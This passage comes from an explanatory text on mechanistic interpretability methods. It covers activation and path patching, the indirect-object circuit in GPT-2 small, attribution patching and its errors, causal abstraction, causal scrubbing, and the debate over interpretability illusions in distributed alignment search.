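2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the logits for the two names.
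3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the head's output with the saved one. Later parts of the network compute as usual on what they now receive.

The usual measure is the logit difference, LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John"). A component that raises every name equally leaves it unchanged, which is useful if the question is how the model chooses between the names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it into a recovery score:

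recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −0.7 in the patched run. The recovery is 2.8/7, or 0.40. "John" still has a higher logit than "Mary", but patching this one head has closed 40% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

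Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logit for each name separately, because this measure can mislead. The corrupted run strongly favours "John", so a patch that merely damages the model may lower the logit for "John" and look like a partial recovery. In the invented example, a patch that removed all preference between the names would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5.

### Restoring the behaviour and breaking it

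The three runs above put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Denoising tests whether the component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse, noising, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, offers both, describes them in these terms, and uses noising by default.

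The two directions can give very different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" in response to the two words together. The corrupted prompt is two random words.

Restoring the head's clean output in the corrupted run does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize". In the clean run, however, corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Noising therefore finds the whole chain, while denoising finds only its last link. (When either of two components would be enough on its own, the pattern reverses.)

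The denoising result shows only that nothing else needs restoring once the neuron has its clean activation. It does not show that the neuron can produce the behaviour by itself, because that activation already reflects all the computation before it.

### The circuit and everything outside it

A researcher can treat a whole circuit as one component and patch it in either direction. The post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* adds the same two interventions on everything outside the circuit, which makes four tests:

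| Test | Prompt | What the researcher overwrites | Result in the circuit's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The circuit, with clean activations | The behaviour returns |
| Necessity | Clean | The circuit, with corrupted activations | The behaviour disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | Everything else, with clean activations | The behaviour does not return |
| Independence | Clean | Everything else, with corrupted activations | The behaviour remains |

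The tests for sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings. Their results can differ because the researcher fixes the values in a different part of the network in each test, and the network recomputes the rest.

Suppose somebody claims that the circuit for our sentence consists only of the heads that copy a name to the end. These heads could well pass the sufficiency test, because their saved outputs already contain "Mary". In the independence test, they recompute those outputs while the activations around them are corrupted. Other heads now mark "Mary" as the repeated name, so the copying heads will probably copy "John" and the circuit will fail. It should also fail the completeness test, because the clean activations around the copying heads would make them copy "Mary" even on the corrupted prompt.

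In the post's toy network, several candidate circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one had the top scores for completeness and independence. Versions of that circuit with the same nodes but different connections still had identical scores. We can't infer from one toy network scored on four inputs how often completeness and independence will distinguish between candidates in a language model, but the example shows that sufficiency and necessity together may not single out one circuit.

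### Direct and indirect effects

Patching a head, like ablating it, also changes the outputs of later heads. The total effect is the full change in the model's output. The direct effect is the change when the later heads keep their old outputs, and the indirect effect is the change that comes only through those heads.

Suppose head A outputs a number a, head B outputs b = 2a, and the logit difference is a + b. If a patch changes a from 1 to 0, the logit difference falls from 3 to 0, a total effect of 3. Holding b at 2 gives a direct effect of 1. Letting only b change gives an indirect effect of 2. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because everything is linear. If b = a and the logit difference were a × b, all three effects would be 1, and adding the direct and indirect effects would count the same change twice.

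Heimersheim and Nanda give a case where the total effect isn't enough to identify a mechanism. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B takes in A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary patching of the two heads can give the same results in both cases.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, separates these cases by changing what one part of the network receives from another. To test the route from a sending head to a receiving head:

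1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a new prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run it on the original prompt with the sender's output from the new prompt and every other head frozen at its original output. Record what the receiver would get as input.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure the logit difference.

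The receiver can also be the final residual stream, in which case the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. "Direct" here includes routes through MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues let recompute in step 3, but excludes routes through other attention heads.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. Their new prompts had the same sentence structure but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so nothing in them indicated which name to choose.

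Patching the direct path to the logits from any one of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head number) caused a large drop in the logit difference, so these heads help to produce the right name. Wang and colleagues found that, on average, 0.59 of the heads' attention went to that name. They also simulated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head. On this evidence, they described the three as "name movers", heads that copy whatever name they attend to.

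The next step was to find out what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". An attention head scores earlier positions by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each of them. Path patching into the name movers' queries picked out four more heads, which steer the name movers away from "John". Repeating the procedure gave 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
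|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry that signal to the end and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, normally "Mary" |
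| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the usual name movers are ablated |

One of the negative name movers is L10H7, the copy-suppression head from the previous section. The induction heads show that a head's label can mislead about its role in a circuit. They attend to the usual place, but here their output carries information about position instead of promoting the token that followed the first "John".

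Wang and colleagues established this with a neat set of swaps. The S-inhibition heads might carry the repeated name itself, or they might carry the position where it first appeared. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but moves its first appearance. Its right answer is still "Mary". Yet when the researchers gave the S-inhibition heads their outputs from prompts like this, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John". Using random names in the original positions lowered it only to 2.45. Reversing both signals gave −3.16. If p and t are +1 when the position and name signals are original and −1 when they are reversed (with t = 0 for random names), the results are close to

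LD = 2.31p + 0.99t

with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference. This is good evidence for a role, because it shows which information changes the result and in which direction.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with their means over the three-name prompts. The average logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful, so this level of faithfulness is not unique to these 26 heads. Such scores also depend on the details of the test.

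They also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They called this requirement completeness, and it is a different test from the one in the table above. The gap was small for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search found sets with a gap as large as 3.09. The account is also incomplete because the researchers did not patch the MLP blocks, even though the model could not do the task at all when they ablated every MLP block after the first.

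### What the second prompt changes

A patching experiment can only find components that respond to the difference between its two prompts. Here are some alterations of "Mary and John … John", loosely following a list by Heimersheim and Nanda:

| Corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is right, and where it stands |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is right, but not where it stands |
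| John and Mary … John | Where the right name stands, but not which name it is |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

None of these will find a head that raises the probability of names in general, since a name should come next in every row. Shuffling all the words would probably expose that head, but it would also destroy the grammar, so a large effect could have almost any cause. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes when looking for components. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the hypothesis mentions.

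Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which name to replace affected which components patching identified. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching measured by logit difference identified one of the three name movers. When they replaced the two names in the first clause and left the second "John" unchanged, it identified all three. They suggest that the first replacement traces where the model determines which name to copy, while the second traces where it handles the names themselves.

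Some researchers have corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors for the important words, so that they don't have to write a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the words. For factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise produced a clear peak in GPT-2 XL around MLP layer 16, which researchers had taken as a sign that the model recalls facts there. The peak was not noticeable when they substituted another landmark. Across their settings, noise gave peaks two to five times higher than replacing the words did. These experiments restored several neighbouring layers together. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, even with noise.

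Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise damages mechanisms as well as removing information. On clean indirect-object prompts, the name movers placed 0.58 of their attention on the right name. If a replacement reverses the roles of the two names, the name movers attend to the other one. With noise, they placed 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought recovery to 1.04 after a replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and noise did not always exaggerate peaks. For addition and subtraction in the model GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave sharper peaks than noise did.

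They also compared logit difference with the probability of the right answer. Probability can't fall below zero, so it can miss a harmful component if corruption has already made the right answer unlikely. After they replaced the second "John", the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, and a head had to lower that by about 0.027 to count as detected. Head 11.10, one of the negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022 and so went undetected, although they did detect it using logit difference.

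Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing words and measuring logit difference, and researchers still largely follow that advice. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that researchers had rarely used noise recently. They also covered patching corrupted activations into clean runs, which the 2023 experiments had left out by patching only clean activations into corrupted runs.

Suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find outside tidy templates. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that matched pairs are much harder to build for natural text and for behaviour that takes several steps, and proposes methods that need no corrupted prompt. *reward-lens* gets its pairs from preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred and a less preferred answer. These pairs are convenient, but the two answers may differ in length, tone and content at once, so a component that responds to the difference could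 be responding to any of these.

Even with a carefully chosen pair of inputs, a swapped activation can make little sense in its new context. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the rest of the corrupted run. It recommends several checks, including patching unrelated activations as a control and testing on new families of prompts.

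### Estimating the effects from gradients

Patching needs a separate run for each component. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but the models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together by backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to find gradients. If a is a component's activation in the run being altered, a′ is its activation on the other prompt, and M is the measure (say, the logit difference), then

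true effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

The estimate treats the slope of M at the current activation as constant all the way to a′. One backward pass gives the slope for every component. Edge attribution patching makes the same estimate for connections between components.

The assumption fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose M(a) = a up to a = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the patch changes a from 2 to 0. The true effect is −1, but the slope at a = 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero and the component looks irrelevant.

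Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 the slopes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying by the change of −2 gives the correct value, −1.

Doing this separately for every component takes a lot of compute. The common shortcut, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' input vectors in varying proportions and averages the gradients for all components over the same few blends. But this changes every part of the network at once, whereas patching changes only one. So, unlike in the example, the average may not equal the effect of patching a single component. The blends also don't correspond to any actual text.

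Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with true patching effects. For the five components with the largest true effects in each case, they measured the average error as a share of the full range of effects. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, attribution patching had an error of 18%, and integrating separately for each head reduced it to 3%. On factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter Google model, integration reduced the error only from 52% to 41%.

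Most of the error, they found, comes from how the rest of the network bends the signal after it leaves the component, and the curvature at the component itself was almost useless for predicting it. They propose adding a second-order term,

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, with δ = a′ − a

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. Applied in five small steps, the correction did about as well as integration in both of those cases. In one large step it could make things worse, and on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M it raised the error from 22% to 47%.

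Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily remove the error in attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's errors tend to recur from prompt to prompt with the same sign, so they don't cancel. In their GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because the errors recur, they could be estimated from exact patching on a few factual prompts, which reduced the error in the average effects by 75 to 79%.

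Different gradient methods can also identify different components as important. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit found by only one of the methods is therefore rather weak evidence about how a model does a particular task, though the comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

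It is sensible to screen components with attribution patching, which takes little compute, and then test the promising ones with exact patching, but the screening can miss important components. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2. It underestimated the effect of head 4.11, a previous-token head, by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th, so a researcher who used exact patching on only the top 20 estimates would not have tested it.

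## Testing a stated role against the network

Patching measures how much the output changes when a component's activation changes. It can also test what the component computes, if the researcher first states the operation and works out what the output should become. Wang and colleagues did something like this when they reversed the position signal in the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, and the model switched to the other name. A more exact hypothesis allows a more exact prediction, and one written as a small program gives one correct output for every swap.

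### Swapping a running total

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two and then add the third. Suppose the network works the same way, and one component, L, holds the sum of the first two numbers. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
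2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save L's activation. If the hypothesis is right, this activation represents 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again with the saved activation in L. The rest of the network still receives the 3.
4. Make the same change in the program. Its running total goes from 3 to 9, so it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. Check whether the network does too.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Inside the network it is ordinary activation patching, but now there is a program that predicts the result.

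With these two inputs, an output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each source number is 3 higher than the base number it replaces, so the network would output 12 if L supplied any two of the three numbers. A source input of (2, 7, 5) gives a different output for each possibility:

| What L supplies | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 7, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
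| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 8 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 9 |
| y + z | 12 | 13 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 14 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the program to agree on every pair of inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs here make a million ordered pairs. For a language model, researchers can test only a sample of these pairs.

Even agreement on all million pairs wouldn't show that the network has added x and y by the time it reaches L. L might instead keep the two numbers separate for a later layer to add. Swapping L would then bring in both source numbers, and the output would still be 12. To test for this, the researcher could look for a direction within L that carries x alone. Swapping only that direction from (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held only the sum, no such direction could work on all pairs, because L's activation would be the same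 for 4 and 5 as for 1 and 8.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, put this comparison in a general form. Treat every activation in the network as a variable, then simplify. Drop the variables that the hypothesis leaves out, group the others so that each group matches one variable in the program, and count different activations as equal if they stand for the same value. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the matching intervention in the program. In symbols,

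τ(N after intervention i) = P after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i under consideration. N is the network, P is the program, τ translates activations into the program's values, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program.

Trained networks seldom satisfy this exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = swaps on which the network and the program give the same output / swaps tested

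A component that does nothing can still score well above zero. If the source numbers have the same sum as the base numbers, the program predicts no change, so swapping an inert component gives the predicted output. This happens 6.7% of the time for two random digits, and far more often with a yes-or-no variable. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, a network is given two pairs of shapes and has to output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The program's intermediate variable is whether the first pair matches. With three equally likely shapes, an inert component would give the predicted output on 5/9 of random swaps, or 56%. An IIA of 60% would therefore be strong evidence in the adding network but almost none in the shape network.

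Sampling adds further uncertainty. Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that researchers usually summarise these experiments with a single number, even if they watched the score as it came in or changed the test along the way.

In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks trained to judge whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs included "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A logical program generated the right answers by comparing matching phrases and combining the results up a tree. A network based on BERT, an early Google transformer, got 88% right, and an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46%. Interchange interventions indicated that the BERT network partly followed the program's structure and that the LSTM did not.

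So the test can reject a hypothesis, which counts in its favour. But the LSTM could barely do the task. It would be harder for the test to tell apart two networks that both do a task well by different methods.

The 2021 paper also compares interchange interventions with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read a property from a component's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that information, whereas an interchange intervention succeeds only if swapping the activation changes the output as the component's stated role predicts.

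### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, the researcher usually predicts a change in the output. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, checks that the output stays the same when the researcher varies everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If L supplies x + y in the adding network, replacing its activation on (1, 2, 3) with its activation on (0, 3, 8) should leave the output at 6, because the first two numbers add up to 3 in both. If L supplied x + z instead, the swap would change the output to 8 + 2 = 10.

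For a whole network, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Draw a diagram of the parts that supposedly matter. For each part, write down which property of the input it supposedly carries.
2. Take an input and start from the output end of the diagram.
3. For each part that feeds in and supposedly matters, pick a random input that shares the relevant property with the original. Then do the same for the parts that feed into that one, and so on back to the start.
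4. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, pick any random input.
5. Run the network with every part using activations from the inputs picked for it, and compute the loss against the original input's right answer. Average over many inputs.

The usual score is the share of the lost performance that comes back:

recovered = (loss with the component resampled − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with the component resampled − normal loss)

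The method's developers tested it on two induction heads in a small two-layer, attention-only language model with eight heads per layer. They used only contexts ending in tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The loss was normally 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the two heads' outputs were replaced with their outputs on an unrelated text, which left a gap of 0.053 to recover.

The standard account of an induction head involves two layers. In "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", a previous-token head in the first layer records at "sat" that the token before it was "cat". In the second layer, the induction head at the second "cat" forms a query from its own token. That query matches the key at "sat", so the head copies "sat". On this account, the query and the copied content come from the tokens themselves, and the key comes from the previous-token head.

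The researchers scrubbed each of these separately and then all three at once, and revised the hypothesis as they went:

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Copied content | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, with attention unrelated to the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The query and key also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
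| As above, but three first-layer heads act on the query as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Those three heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy carries the same information as the current token, so attending to either gives the same result. Averaging the heads' attention over many texts had hidden this pattern.

The 35% is the share of the heads' benefit that remained when they had only the information the standard account allows them, which gave a loss of about 0.194. It is not the share of the mechanism that the account describes. The heads may still find the earlier occurrence and promote what followed it, but the account's claim about which information they use to do so failed.

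A score can also rise because the hypothesis is less specific. Recovery rose to 91% when the researchers left the three heads and the previous-token head alone, but that version no longer specified what those heads contribute to the query and key. The 86% is more informative because the hypothesis behind it could have failed in more ways. A hypothesis that everything matters would score 100%, because there would be nothing to resample. Scores can even exceed 100% if the scrubbing removes something harmful, and such a gain could offset a real mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis.

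### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, stated a role as explicit arithmetic. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. We can also do this sum by adding angles on the clock face, since 150° + 270° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the angle for two o'clock.

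They concluded that the network adds angles too. It turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. A higher frequency means that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle more times. The network then combines the two inputs using standard identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a logit that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

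With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong one, which is always 1/113 of a turn away and has a cosine of about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But the nearest wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so adding the cosines for several frequencies gives the right answer a clearly higher score. The trained network relied on five frequencies.

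This account predicts that deleting the five frequencies from the activations or logits should ruin the network's performance, while deleting all the others should do little harm. Nanda and colleagues found both. Together these results are much better evidence than a removal effect alone, because the hypothesis predicted exactly which part of the signal would matter.

The deletions don't test whether the network uses the trigonometric identity, however, because a network could combine the same five frequencies by some other formula. Nanda and colleagues relied on inspecting the weights and activations for that part of the account.

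Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers now reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that run from input to output. Induction heads alone don't meet that standard. The modular-addition account comes close, but it describes a small network trained on a single task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama, a general language model, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so we can't assume that a larger model will solve a similar problem by computing on a circle.

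### Searching for a direction

So far each test has assumed that we know where to look. In practice a variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also carries other information, so that no single neuron or head passes the test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addressed this with distributed alignment search, which learns where to make the swap. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

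a_patched = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base)v

This copies the source's value along v and leaves the rest of the base activation unchanged. If the base activation is (3, 4), the source activation is (7, 1) and v is (1, 0), the result is (7, 4). The search freezes the network's weights and adjusts v by gradient descent until the swaps make the network's output match the program's as closely as possible. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. The same procedure works for several directions at once.

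In a small network trained to compare pairs of shapes, the search found the expected program exactly, but only in directions that mixed many neurons, so patching neurons one at a time would have missed it.

But the search optimises the same result that is meant to be evidence for the hypothesis. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a toy network to show how this can mislead. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, and it comes from h₃, because h₂ is always zero and the output ignores h₁.

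Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component, changes the base activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃. The patch uses the difference between the two inputs in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, to change h₂, which is normally inactive but can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that carries the position signal in the indirect-object task, once in the MLP block of layer 8 and once in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP block. The figures below show the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on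 average.

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

(For the residual stream, "ignores" refers only to the queries of the name-mover heads, since other later heads can read every direction.)

In the residual stream, the three patches had similar effects. In the MLP block, the direction seemed to carry nearly half the signal, but swapping the whole block had a slight opposite effect. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of the activation that the block's output weights discard. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activated a pathway that is dormant when the model runs normally. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random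 ones.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They apply the test to the toy network's h₃, which everyone agrees is the right place. Only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of the direction (0, 0, 1) can affect the output. Patching 5 into 1 with this shorter vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

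That calculation doesn't work as an objection, because the loss comes from the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.2, so only a fifth of the effect is left. Patching along the rescaled vector copies the whole of 2h₂ + h₃ from the source and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result worse. The same is true for the misleading direction, though. The output of this toy network is a single number that only one direction can affect, so the test can't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one, however we scale the vectors. The test can distinguish them in GPT-2 small, where the MLP block writes 768 numbers.

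Wu and colleagues also make a more general point that is harder to answer. Activations vary along whatever directions the inputs and earlier layers produce, and there is no reason why later layers should use all of them. A genuine representation will usually have some part that later layers don't use, and removing that part can weaken a patch even if nothing is wrong with the patch.

They also argue that the search in the MLP block failed. The direction it found flipped only 4.2% of predictions, whereas they often see IIA values around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share such a signal, so a component that reliably removes half the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

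Part of the dispute is about the word "illusion". Both sides accept that patching the direction controls the output. But the −8% is strong evidence against the claim that the MLP block supplies the position signal when the model runs normally. The block could still be described as containing two position signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description fits their result, but they expect to find such directions in every MLP block that sits between two communicating components, and it would be odd if all of those blocks held a pair of perfectly cancelling signals. Comparing the direction with the whole component is a simple check that would have caught the problem here.

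### More than one account can fit

Distributed alignment search looks for variables stored along straight directions in a network's activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network might well store a variable along a curve. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under what they call reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between activations and program variables can be arbitrarily complicated.

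The reason is roughly that, if an activation still contains enough information to identify the input, a powerful enough translation can recover the input, do the program's calculation itself, and pick a new activation that leads to the required output. A perfect score would then reflect the power of the translation rather than how the network works.

Restricting the search to straight directions avoids that result, but then the test depends on the assumption that networks store variables in this way. The search may miss a variable that is stored differently. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the restriction, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow to get a higher score.

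Simple translations don't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small networks trained on logical functions. They found that different circuits could each reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that the same circuit could have different interpretations. Several algorithms passed interchange tests on one network, and one algorithm could match several subspaces.

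Makelov and colleagues' toy network also has this property. They point out that if we rotate the axes of its hidden layer, the "misleading" direction takes over the role of h₃. The network's arithmetic gives us no reason to prefer one set of axes. In the GPT-2 example, the choice of axes is less arbitrary, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from the MLP block with activations from the residual stream, and the architecture keeps these apart.

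Some descriptions of a component are still better than others. In the adding network, a single swap fitted three hypotheses about L, and a better source input eliminated two of them. Testing L as a whole couldn't distinguish a stored sum from two stored numbers, but swapping part of L could. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. Looking at them and weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers say which hypotheses their experiments can't tell apart. For example, a researcher could report that L carries x and y to the output, either as a sum or separately, without claiming to know which.

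### Which claim the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort interpretability claims using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observations show what goes together, interventions show what changes what, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence of one kind doesn't by itself support a claim of a later kind. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

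| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | We can predict refusal from the activations in this layer | Whether the layer produces the refusal |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, a particular change would have caused a refusal | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

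*From Observation to Intervention* examined three mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised MLP blocks, called experts. Engineers who want a smaller model often remove experts that the router seldom uses or that have weak activations. But in these three models, after correction for multiple comparisons, none of the observational measures predicted which experts mattered when the researchers intervened on them.

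Joshi and colleagues also classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. That estimate depends heavily on how one reads ordinary verbs. For instance, they counted "encodes" as potentially a counterfactual claim, but they accept that some authors use such words by convention, so the estimate is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

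They describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for neural networks. Nobody can rerun the past with one thing changed to test a claim about a person or an economy, but we can rerun a network. For example, to find out what a model would have output on a prompt with head 7 set to zero, we set head 7 to zero and run the prompt again.

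The difficulty arises again when the claim is about a concept instead of a specified activation. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had represented the request as harmful, we need to know which activation counts as representing harm and what else should stay fixed. Both depend on how activations correspond to concepts, and therefore on the issues in the dispute about subspaces.

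## Removing several components: redundancy, compensation and interaction

Setting one head to zero may barely change a model's output, even if that head was supplying the answer. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once. The logit difference on the indirect-object task fell by only 5%, although the model should have failed without these heads. When the researchers repeated path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads writing the name, and they called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers.

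A small effect from removing a component doesn't show that the component is inactive. Another component may do the same work on every run, when the network's output needs only one of them (standing redundancy), or a later component may change its output when the earlier one is missing (self-repair). A researcher can tell these apart by recording the surviving component's output before and after the ablation. If that output stays the same, the component was already doing the work in the intact network. If it changes, the component's behavior after the ablation is poor evidence of its role in the intact network.

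Hu and colleagues describe a biological case in mice preparing to move. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor region on one side of the brain, the planning activity recovered quickly once the silencing ended. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Apparently either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

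### When either head is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose a model's score on a task ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on two heads, A and B. The table compares a model that needs only one of the heads, a model that needs both, and a model in which each head adds half the score.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
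| Score with one head | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score with both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of removing one head from the intact model | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring one head when both are missing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each head | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
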